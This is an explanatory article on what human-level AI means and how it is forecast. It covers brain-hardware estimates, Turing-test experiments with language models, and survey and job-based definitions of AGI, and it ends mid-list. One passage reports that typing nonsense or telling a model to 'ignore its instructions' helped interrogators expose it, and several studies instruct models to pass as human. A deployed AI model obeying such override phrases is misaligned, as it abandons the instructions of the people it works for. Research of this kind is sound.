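# Human-Level and Humanlike Intelligence: Definitions, Brain-Hardware Comparisons and AI Forecasts

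## What a forecast of human-level AI needs

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) is the ability of a machine to do what people can do, as well as people do it. Researchers have tried to predict its arrival since at least 1950, when the British mathematician Alan Turing guessed how well computers would hold a conversation by the end of the century. Many later forecasters estimated how fast the brain computes, or how many connections it has, and then worked out when engineers could build or afford a machine to match. Many recent writers call the goal *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI with broad and roughly human-level ability, though they set different thresholds for it.

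### Target, requirement and trend

A forecast of human-level AI has three parts. The target is the thing whose arrival the forecaster is trying to predict, such as a machine that can do any office job. The requirement is the amount of something measurable, usually computing power, that the forecaster thinks the target needs. The trend is how fast the available amount is growing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, describes the usual version, in which modellers project computing resources forward until they match an "anchor point", typically an estimate of the brain's capacity.

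An invented example shows the arithmetic; none of its numbers is real. A forecaster wants to know when a $1,000 computer will do office work as well as a typical clerk. She supposes that this takes 10^17 operations per second (a one followed by 17 zeros), because she believes the brain works at that speed. Today $1,000 buys 10^14 operations per second, and the amount it buys doubles every two years. The shortfall is a factor of 1,000, which is very nearly ten doublings, so she forecasts the machine for twenty years from now. In general:

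waiting time = doubling time × log₂(amount required ÷ amount available)

Because the forecast depends on the logarithm of the computing power required, a large error in that requirement changes the date relatively little. If the clerk's work takes ten times as much computing, the date moves back by only 3.3 doublings, or less than seven years. An error in the trend affects the whole wait, so if computing power doubles every three years instead of two, a wait of twenty years becomes thirty. The formula gives only the date when a fast enough computer arrives. It is a further assumption that the computer will then do a clerk's work, since somebody still has to write or train the software.

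Changing the target can move the date further than either of these errors. Sarma and colleagues report a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date for "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, was 2047. For the similar-sounding "full automation of labour", when machines can do the same for every occupation, the median was 2116, 69 years later. Surveys ask directly for a date, so they don't show what requirement and trend each respondent assumed, if any. Forecasters also differ in whether they mean the first working system in a laboratory, its widespread use or its effect on the economy. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

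### Human-level and humanlike

"Human-level" describes how well a machine performs, so the term needs a measure and a group of people to compare the machine with. Among the definitions that Sarma and colleagues collect, one requires the level of a typical worker and another that of the best professionals in nearly every kind of mental work. "Humanlike" describes how closely a machine resembles people in behaviour, learning or inner working. A machine can easily be one without the other, but older forecasts often use the two words interchangeably.

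A conventional chess engine beats every living player by examining millions of positions a second, which no person can do. Its play is well above human level, but its method is not humanlike. A crude chatbot can seem humanlike without being human-level. If its programmer makes it pause, mistype and change the subject when it has no answer, talking to it may feel like talking to a distracted person, although it could not do that person's job.

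Current language models are humanlike in some respects and not in others. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) notes that ChatGPT writes personally enough for some people to fall in love with it. The way these models learn is much less humanlike. *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022), a researcher's essay, estimates that someone who read without a break for 80 years would get through about 10 billion words, while language models were already training on at least ten times as much. The evidence on whether their networks work like brains is mixed. The science historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all", but the neuroscientist Ev Fedorenko and her team found that artificial networks and human brains process sentences in somewhat similar ways.

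Cobb's objection is a reason not to call these systems humanlike, but they could still be human-level, because a machine can do a job differently from a person. Forecasters who reason from the brain don't have to assume that human-level AI will be humanlike. They take the brain as the one working example of general intelligence and assume either that engineers' methods will be about as efficient as the brain's or that forecasters can correct for the difference.

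A machine's performance on one task is a poor guide to its performance on others. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that things people find hard, such as chess, can be easy for machines, while much of what people do without effort is extremely difficult for machines. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* gives the example of driving, where enthusiasts for self-driving cars underestimated what a brain does on an ordinary trip to work. A machine's abilities may therefore reach the human level at different times, so a forecaster has to say which ones count.

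### Neurons, artificial units and parameters

A neuron is a nerve cell. It receives chemical signals from other neurons, mostly on branching arms called dendrites, and some of these signals excite it while others inhibit it. If it becomes active enough, an electrical pulse travels down a long fiber called the axon and releases chemicals onto the next cells. The contact point between two neurons is called a synapse. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with use, and the brain stores much of what it learns in these changes.

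An artificial neural network imitates this arrangement in arithmetic. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function *f*:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the *x*'s are the inputs, the *w*'s are the weights and *b* is a constant that shifts the total. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, the numbers that change as it learns. A layer of 1,000 units that each take in the same 1,000 inputs has a million weights. A parameter sets the strength of a connection, roughly as a synapse does. Forecasters often compare the number of parameters in a network with the number of synapses in a brain, but whether one parameter is equivalent to one synapse is an open question.

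A unit in an artificial neural network is much simpler than a biological neuron. Tomaso Poggio, a founder of computational neuroscience, calls such units "caricatures of biological neurons" in Quanta Magazine. In a maggot, a single neuron with 130 inputs and 200 outputs signals how far the body has stretched by firing faster as the stretch increases. A modern artificial network needs between five and eight layers of units to reproduce the complexity of one biological neuron.

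A developer pays to train a network once per model, but pays to run it at every use. Training starts from random weights. In the language-model training that *Of artificial intelligence, machine learning, and the human brain* (Agoston, 2024) describes, the program hides words in a large body of text, has the network fill them in, and adjusts the weights until the output agrees with the right answer. Other language models predict the next word instead. Running a network means giving the trained network new input and computing its output, normally with the weights fixed.

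### Counting computation

The usual unit of computation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. FLOP measures the total amount of computation, like the distance a car has covered, while FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, measures speed. Writers often confuse the two, partly because "FLOPS" can stand for either. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake in a footnote that expresses training computation in operations per second.

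Forecasters need a figure in FLOP/s to estimate how powerful a computer must be to match a working brain, and a total in FLOP to estimate what it takes to train a human-level system. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, used FLOP/s in its report on the first question. A hypothetical language model with 10 billion parameters illustrates the difference. To produce one word, it must do about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP, so producing ten words a second requires a computer that sustains 2 × 10^11 FLOP/s. Training takes roughly three times as much computation per word, because the program must also work out how to change each parameter. Training on a trillion words therefore takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The supercomputer Frontier, for which *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* gives a speed of 1.685 × 10^18 FLOP/s, could do this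 in about ten hours at full speed, and a slower machine would need longer to do the same total.

Figures this large and uncertain are easiest to handle in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. In the essay on the scale of the brain, the researcher acknowledges that its conclusions may be off by one or two orders of magnitude. If computing power doubles every two years, an error of two orders of magnitude, a factor of a hundred, shifts a forecast by about 13 years.

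Most of the older forecasts used Moore's law as their trend. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the period to two years. Forecasters borrowed the name for a related trend, the fall in the price of a given amount of computing, which for decades continued at a broadly similar pace. For training, a company can also use more computation at once by spending more money, whether or not chips get cheaper.

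### The brain in numbers

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and on the order of 100 trillion synapses, and it runs on about 20 watts. Only the power figure is fairly secure. Textbooks long gave 100 billion neurons, but Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, found no direct count behind that number. Her group broke brain tissue down into a suspension of loose cell nuclei and counted those. The 86 billion figure is the average for four men's brains.

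Goriely (2024) calculated in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that, with only four brains sampled, the average for men could be anywhere between 73 and 99 billion neurons, with 95% confidence. A second study, of five elderly women, gave 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has explained the gap. This uncertainty is uncomfortable for biologists but hardly matters for forecasting, because the highest of these figures is about 1.6 times the lowest, which would move the invented forecast above by less than a year and a half.

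Synapse counts are less precise. *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* estimates that the cerebral cortex alone has about 100 trillion dendritic spines, the small knobs where most excitatory synapses sit. *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* uses a deliberately low figure of 1,000 synapses per neuron, which gives 16 trillion synapses in the cortex.

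Frontier draws 21 million watts, about a million times as much as a brain. Comparing their efficiency also requires an estimate of the brain's computing speed, and those estimates differ widely.

The brain is also far from uniform. The cerebral cortex, its folded outer layer, does most of the work of perception, language and deliberate thought. The cerebellum, tucked in behind the brainstem, coordinates movement, gait and muscle tone, and damage to it can also disturb planning, mood and language, according to *Neurophysiology of the cerebellum and clinical correlations*. Herculano-Houzel's figures show how badly size predicts the number of neurons in each:

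| Part of the brain | Mass | Share of mass | Neurons | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex | 1,233 g | 82% | 16 billion | 19% |
| Cerebellum | 154 g | 10% | 69 billion | 80% |
| Everything else | about 120 g | 8% | about 1 billion | about 1% |

Forecasters have paid special attention to vision because scientists understand it comparatively well. Vision begins in the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. On the order of 100 million light-sensitive cells there turn light into electrical and chemical signals, which further layers of neurons process before they leave the eye. Only about one million ganglion cells (Zouache, 2022, *Variability in Retinal Neuron Populations and Associated Variations in Mass Transport Systems*) carry the output to the brain along their fibres.

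The visual cortex, at the back of the head, interprets signals from the eyes. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered in cats that it passes these signals through successive layers of neurons, which respond first to lines and then to increasingly complex shapes. Engineers later built a simplified version of this scheme into the networks that recognise objects in photographs. The size of the visual cortex depends on which areas are counted. By the figures in *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many*, the primary visual area takes up about 1.5% of the grey matter, the tissue that holds most of the cell bodies, while the whole zone of visual areas around it takes up 22.9%. Estimates for the whole brain that are scaled up from "the visual cortex" can therefore differ fifteenfold.

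The language areas lie mainly in the frontal and temporal lobes of the left hemisphere. They retrieve words and combine them into grammatical, meaningful sentences, whether a person is reading or listening. In *The Extended Language Network*, Wolna, Wright and colleagues (2026) scanned 772 people as they read sentences and strings of made-up words, and looked for areas that responded more to the sentences. They found 17 areas besides the well-known core, including some in the cerebellum. Even with these included, the language network occupies less than 5% of the grey matter.

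Sizing a machine by the brain's total number of neurons mostly means sizing it by the cerebellum, where nearly all neurons are tiny granule cells with only about five synapses each. The total also doesn't track ability across species. The African elephant has 257 billion neurons, three times the human number. But *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) found 251 billion of them in the cerebellum, which leaves about 6 billion in the rest of the brain.

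## Passing as human in conversation

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he found too vague, with one about a three-player game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends them typed questions and has to say which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's place. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often with the machine as with the man.

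Most experimenters simplify this by having the machine pretend to be a person of either sex. They say it passes if interrogators do no better than chance at telling it from a real person. This is what people now usually mean by the Turing test.

Typing hides voices and bodies, which Turing thought irrelevant, while the questions can cover almost anything. His examples include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum. In his sample dialogue, the answer to the sum takes thirty seconds and is wrong by 100, since quick, exact arithmetic would reveal a machine. He admitted that a machine might do badly in the game because it thought so differently from a person. Failure therefore proves little, but he took success as enough to say that a machine thinks. The game directly measures how humanlike a machine's conversation is.

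### Turing's forecast of storage and performance

Turing predicted that in about fifty years programmers would be able to make a computer with about 10^9 bits of storage play the imitation game well. An average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning, so the machine would have to fool at least three interrogators in ten. An interrogator who guessed at random would be right 50% of the time.

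The 70% figure was a prediction about progress, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot explains in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, but many later writers have taken it as the pass mark. She says Turing's standard was the comparison with the man. In 1952 Turing said it would be at least 100 years before a machine passed.

Turing based his storage figure on estimates of the brain's capacity, which at the time ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 bits. He favored the low end and believed that most of the capacity held visual impressions and only a very small fraction was used for the higher kinds of thinking. He wrote that he would be surprised if the game took more than 10^9 bits, at least against a blind opponent. For comparison, he put the 11th edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica at 2 × 10^9 bits.

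Turing's prediction was already a hardware forecast. He set the storage requirement by taking an estimate of the brain's capacity and reducing it. He said much less about how hardware would improve. The computer at Manchester stored about 165,000 bits, and he thought 10^7 was practicable with the techniques of 1950, so engineers had half a century to increase storage another 100-fold. He saw no need for faster machines, because their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

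The remaining problem was programming. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people would need the whole fifty years to fill the machine's memory. He suggested writing a simpler program that imitated a child's mind and then teaching it.

The hardware part of the forecast came true. A store of 10^9 bits is 125 megabytes, and an ordinary home computer in 2000 had roughly that much working memory and many times more on its hard disk.

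The performance half of Turing's prediction failed. Moor (2001), in *The status and future of the Turing test*, judged that the 2000 contest for the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot competition, had refuted it. Shah and Warwick (2010), in *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel‐paired imitation game*, found that no machine in the 2008 contest fooled even 30% of interrogators in five-minute paired conversations. In 2014 the organisers of another event announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed, with 30% as the pass mark. Its developers had presented it as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have led the judges to excuse its mistakes.

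### Experiments with language models

*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports the first well-controlled success, 24 years after Turing's date. The researchers recruited 500 people online. Each interrogator chatted for five minutes with one partner, then judged whether it was a person or a program. Interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people 67% of the time. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to play a terse young person who used slang, occasionally misspelled words and didn't take the game very seriously. They also delayed its replies to imitate typing.

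By these figures, interrogators identified GPT-4 correctly 46% of the time, well below Turing's 70%. But an interrogator who talks to only one partner at a time can call every partner human. Turing's three-player version prevents this because the interrogator knows that one of the two partners is a machine.

The same researchers ran that version in 2025 and published the final paper, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, who played 1,023 games. In each game, an interrogator talked to a person and a program at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then decided which one was human. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture, interrogators chose it over the real person 73% of the time. When its instructions explained the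 test and told it to convince the interrogator but gave it no character, they chose it 36% of the time.

These conversations were short, with a median of eight messages, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and conversations fixed at fifteen minutes. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time.

*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result. The researchers ran 37 games with GPT-4-Turbo, with no time limit and the players in separate rooms, and interrogators identified the model in 36 of them. The researchers suggest that short time limits may explain other teams' positive results, but in their own data the length of a game had no significant effect on accuracy. The model and its instructions are a more likely explanation. GPT-4-Turbo was an older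 model, and the researchers had told it to answer in formal language, whereas Jones and Bergen asked for slang.

Temtsin and colleagues also ran the game with a man and a woman, which gives the comparison Turing asked for. Interrogators correctly identified the woman in 16 of 37 games, or 43%. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, interrogators were right 27% of the time against GPT-4.5 and 41% against GPT-5. By these figures, both models deceived people about as well as the men did, or better, but the players and rules differed too much between the studies for a firm conclusion.

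In the newest replication, *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) also removed the time limit. They tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish and expected it to fail because models are trained on much less Finnish than English. They asked the model to write its own instructions from the description that human players received. Of 36 judges, 17 chose correctly, 16 chose wrongly and three were undecided. With so few judges, the experiment could have missed a moderate ability to tell the model from a human. Still, the result weakens the objection that models pass only because researchers tell them how to seem human.

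| Experiment | Time | System | Taken for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, one partner | 5 minutes | GPT-4, with character | 54% |
| | | ELIZA | 22% |
| Jones and Bergen, two partners | 5 minutes | GPT-4.5, with character | 73% |
| | | LLaMa-3.1-405B, with character | 56% |
| | | LLaMa-3.1-405B, no character | 38% |
| | | GPT-4.5, no character | 36% |
| | | ELIZA | 23% |
| | | GPT-4o, no character | 21% |
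| Jones and Bergen, two partners | 15 minutes | GPT-5, with character | 59% |
| | | LLaMa-3.1-405B, with character | 56% |
| | | ELIZA | 17% |
| Temtsin and colleagues, two partners | no limit | GPT-4-Turbo | 3% |
| Segersven and Henttonen, two partners | no limit | ChatGPT 5.2, own instructions | 44% |

Together these experiments show that a suitably instructed model can pass as human in a typed conversation of five to fifteen minutes, and probably longer. Passing in speech is harder. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people correctly classified 84% of spoken dialogues between a person and a machine.

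The successful models use far more storage than Turing predicted. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 6.5 × 10^12 bits at the usual 16 bits each. That is about 6,500 times his figure and well within the range he quoted for the whole brain. A smaller model might also pass, and much of what this one stores is irrelevant to the imitation game, so the storage required may be lower. Turing was more accurate about the method, since engineers did succeed by training a machine instead of writing out everything it should say.

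### ELIZA, the lookup table and human culture

ELIZA is a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules to imitate a psychotherapist. *Who are you?* (2026) recounts that its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, objected when people treated it as a candidate for Turing's test. Nobody thinks ELIZA has human-level intelligence, yet in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, the online workers chose it over a real person 27% of the time. Turing forecast that judges in 2000 would be right no more than 70% of the time, and so wrong at least 30% of the time. ELIZA came within three points of that level, so it would make a poor definition of human-level AI. A pass mark of 50% clearly excludes ELIZA.

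Critics of the test have long argued that people see a mind in almost anything that talks. ELIZA's score partly supports this, but many of the interrogators who judged it human did so because they found it sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI. Interrogators compare each partner with their idea of how machines behave. That idea changes as machines do, so the same program can do better or worse from one decade to the next.

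The philosopher Ned Block made a more basic objection in 1981. He imagined programmers who write down every message that could open a conversation, a sensible reply to each, every possible response to that reply, and so on until the test's time runs out. Their machine looks up the conversation so far in this enormous table and prints the stored answer. It would pass the test without doing anything we would call thinking. If such a machine is possible in principle, good conversation doesn't guarantee intelligence.

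Defenders of the test reply that nobody could build Block's lookup table. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Graham Oppy and David Dowe cite Drew McDermott's calculation that a table for fifty exchanges would need about 10^22278 entries. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. A real machine that passes must therefore do something cleverer than look up answers, and its success can still be good evidence of intelligence. Oppy and Dowe add that ruling out the table doesn't rule out every other way of faking intelligence. A language model's few trillion bits could hold only a vanishingly small part of the table, so it has to compute its replies from something much more compact, but that alone doesn't settle whether it understands them.

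Robert French objected in 1990 that the Turing test detects human culture and experience instead of intelligence in general. An interrogator could ask whether "Flugblogs" is a good name for a breakfast cereal, or whether a pen would be better as a weapon than a grand piano would be as a wheelbarrow. French expected people who share a culture to give similar answers, because they draw on many associations formed by living in it. The answers of a very intelligent machine that had not lived in that culture would reveal that it wasn't human. He concluded that a machine could pass only if its mind were humanlike down to the level of these associations, and that building one was almost impossibly difficult.

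Oppy and Dowe doubt that people agree so closely on such associations. French considered "Flugly" a fine name for a teddy bear, but one of them thinks it would be entirely unsuitable because it sounds like a rude word from his student days. They also argue that few interrogators would think of such questions, and that a machine able to learn might pick up the associations as children do.

Language models have since learned many of them from text. In the five-minute games of Jones and Bergen, asking about human experiences was among the least effective strategies, while typing nonsense or telling the program to ignore its instructions worked best. French was wrong about how hard the test would be for machines, at least in the form researchers have used. But some gaps remain. In an earlier test among rock climbers that Segersven and Henttonen describe, a model had the slang and the facts right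 but couldn't talk convincingly about fear.

French's point about what the test measures has held up better. Interrogators asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of the five-minute games. Not knowing something was one of the best clues that a partner was human, so a machine that knows more than people has to hide that to pass. Benjamin Bergen, one of the two researchers, says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

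### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

A famous bet uses a much stricter test. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, Kurzweil expected the hardware and software for emulating human intelligence to exist by then. The two men staked $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and the proceeds go to the winner's chosen charity.

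*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text message, for two hours per candidate. That makes 24 hours of interviews in a single trial, and a session has at least three trials. The computer must meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

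Two hours is eight times as long as the longest conversations in the experiments by Jones and Bergen, and it leaves time to return to earlier answers, teach the candidate something new or work through a hard problem together. A committee also chooses the judges, so it can pick people who know the weaknesses of language models. The results so far therefore don't decide the bet. Kurzweil dismissed Eugene Goostman and expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus have put his chance of winning at 85% (*Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, 2020).

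### The claim that human-level AI already exists

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of UC San Diego argued in *Nature* that current language models are artificial general intelligence. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen of the Turing-test experiments.) According to Erika Johnson of the university, they define general intelligence by breadth (ability in many areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance in each). They don't require anything that no individual person can do, such as knowing everything or never making mistakes. They also don't require a humanlike design or a body. The physicist Stephen Hawking, for example, communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody doubted his intelligence.

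They propose three levels of evidence rather than one decisive test. The lowest is adequate conversation, which the Turing test checks. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals at academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. They argue that the best models meet the first two, and that people require no more than this to call a person intelligent.

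The argument depends largely on comparing the model with a single person. A model can match one person's range of abilities without matching the best specialist in every field, let alone everything people can do collectively. The argument also assumes that the same performance is equally good evidence in a machine and in a person.

In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) attacked that assumption. He argued that nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behaviour, but engineers designed language models and know that they work by predicting the next piece of text. In his view, this principle explains what the models do without any appeal to understanding, so establishing general intelligence would require finding behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain.

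This standard is hard to accept. Knowing what a network learned to predict is different from knowing how it arrives at a particular answer, and Leon Bergen told Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. Even a complete account wouldn't obviously count against the models' intelligence. If it did, a complete explanation of the brain would count against human intelligence too. Vannacci could reply that people qualify as intelligent however their brains work, because the concept of intelligence comes from them. But then a machine that its builders fully understood could never qualify, whatever it could do.

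Turing also predicted that by 2000 one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Vannacci's reply shows that this was still untrue in 2026. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports a possible explanation from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, which is that whenever machines master something that seemed to need real intelligence, people decide that it never did.

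For a forecast, the dispute over understanding matters less than the choice of evidence. "Human-level" concerns what a system can do, and Vannacci doesn't deny that language models do well in conversation and exams. Chen and his colleagues rely on this kind of performance. They reject commercial standards such as perfect reliability or profitability, which they think may result from general intelligence but aren't part of its definition. An employer who wants to know whether a machine can replace a member of staff would need to consider both its performance and the commercial standards.

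## Doing the work that people do

In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass it, he wrote in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, "AI programs must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". He suggested measuring progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. A machine could pass without seeming human, and nobody would have to decide whether it understands anything. Many forecasters now use similar targets, but they disagree about which people the machine must match and how much of their work it must do.

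### Definitions by tasks and by jobs

Nilsson's fraction can rise gradually, whereas most later writers set a threshold. OpenAI's charter, which Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition doesn't specify which humans, or whether to measure work by hours, wages or number of tasks. Since physical work such as nursing, building and cooking is valuable too, a system that outperformed everyone at desk work might still fall short of "most".

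The best-known survey definitions are stricter. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and full automation of labour (FAOL) as the point when "all occupations are fully automatable" by the same standard. For both, respondents had to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption", so a machine that someone could build counts even if nobody uses it.

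*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) adapted its definition of HLMI from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, whose definition required only that a machine could do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) used a definition between those two for a 2019 survey. Machines had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do each task in 2019.

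In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a scale. An "emerging" AGI is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise the higher levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "competent" system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "expert" system the 90th and a "virtuoso" system the 99th, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The tasks are non-physical but include learning new skills. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues accept that physical abilities would make a system more general but don't require them.

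Two definitions from 2026 also leave out physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) requires an AI "as good as most human experts" at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. Mollick points out that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs, so a system could meet his definition without being able to replace many people.

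| Definition | People compared | Amount of work | Cost | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's employment test | People who normally do the job | A fraction of all jobs | Not stated | Included |
| OpenAI's charter | "Humans" | Most economically valuable work | Not stated | Not excluded |
| Müller and Bostrom | A typical human | Most professions | Not stated | Not excluded |
| HLMI | Human workers | Every task | Below human cost | Not excluded |
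| FAOL | Human workers | Every occupation | Below human cost | Not excluded |
| Zhang and colleagues | Median person paid for the task | Over 90% of relevant tasks | Not stated | Included |
| Levels of AGI, "competent" | Median skilled adult | Most tasks in a wide range | Not stated | Not required |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 90th-percentile professional | 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Up to five times human cost | Excluded |
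| Mollick | Most human experts | Most intellectual tasks on a computer | Not stated | Excluded |

None of these definitions specifies how fast the machine must work. A machine that took a month to do an hour's work would hardly do it "better", but respondents have to decide for themselves whether speed counts.

### Which people, and at what price

The essay *Taboo "human-level intelligence"* objects that no human would have human-level intelligence if the term required equaling the best person in every field. One reader who replied took the term to mean an average person, while another accepted anything from the 10th percentile upwards. An average adult is a poor standard for skilled work such as surgery, which most adults can't do at all. This is a good reason to compare a machine with people who have the relevant skill, as Morris and colleagues do, or with people paid to do the task, as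 Zhang and colleagues do.

The standard can also change over time. Accountants who use AI may get more done than accountants did ten years ago, which makes them harder to beat. Zhang and colleagues therefore fixed the comparison at 2019 performance, and the Forecasting Research Institute fixed it at 2025. The definition of HLMI sets no such date, so a respondent could compare the machine with today's workers or with future workers who have AI tools.

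Even a precise percentile is hard to apply without a list of tasks and good data on how well people do them. Scientific American notes that *Levels of AGI* didn't specify which tasks to use, how many of them make a system general or how to measure human skill. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on those levels, finds that existing tests still lack robust comparisons with human performance. According to *Defining AI Agents*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to sorting systems into just "narrow" and "general", and propose five degrees of generality instead.

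AI Impacts (2014), a project that studies AI forecasts, distinguishes a machine that can do what a person does, whatever the cost, from one that can do it as cheaply as a person. A system that costs ten billion dollars a year to run might teach us a lot about what machines can do, but it wouldn't replace any workers. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, AGI could arrive while people were still cheaper for most work. The distinction also matters for hardware forecasts, because a government can afford a fast enough computer long before an ordinary employer can.

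Quality raises a similar problem. AI Impacts imagines machines that replace every hairdresser by giving slightly worse haircuts very cheaply. If those machines don't count as human-level, people could lose all their jobs to machines that never reach human level. If they do count, it's hard to set a limit on how much worse a machine's work can be. But if the definition requires machines to replace people completely, a few customers who insist on human waiters could delay the date of human-level AI indefinitely.

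On the same page, AI Impacts also argues that the first machine to match people at everything will be far better than people at many things, and may seem "very super-human". Machines reach the human level in different skills at different times, and they usually keep improving at the earlier skills while they catch up on the rest. Suppose machines match people at arithmetic in 1950, at chess in 1997 and at plumbing in 2045. A definition that requires all three is first met in 2045, when machines have already been superhuman at arithmetic and chess for decades.

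The gap between the first skill and the last could be short if one learning method improved them all together. Some tasks, such as folding a shirt, also leave little room for improvement. But machines already do arithmetic and play chess far better than any person, so a machine that only equalled people at everything would be worse at both than existing software. "Human-level" therefore covers a period, and the definition determines which part of it a forecaster is predicting. HLMI comes at the end because it requires every task, while a definition that requires "most" tasks is met earlier. Forecasts of transformative AI concern large economic effects, which could begin before either definition is met.

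Another definition could count a machine as human-level if it is as valuable as a person overall, with its strengths making up for its weaknesses. AI Impacts rejects this definition because some companies already pay more for a microscope than for a worker. A machine can be as valuable as a person without being able to think, plan or act on its own.

### Two dates from one survey

In October 2023 Grace and colleagues emailed researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. They offered $50 for taking part, and 15% of those with working addresses responded, a total of 2,778 people. To keep the survey short, they gave each person a random selection of the questions, so 1,714 people answered questions about HLMI and 774 answered questions about FAOL.

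Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The others estimated the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. The researchers fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The dates they report are the years in which the average curve reaches 50%, which were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL.

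The two ways of asking gave different answers, though they should have given the same one. People who named years put HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. The 2047 date combines both groups with equal weight, because nobody knows which method is more accurate.

The 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL is stranger. A job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or very nearly. Because Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, the gap is unlikely to come from asking different kinds of researchers. They say they don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities:

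- Respondents may not think of an occupation as a collection of tasks.
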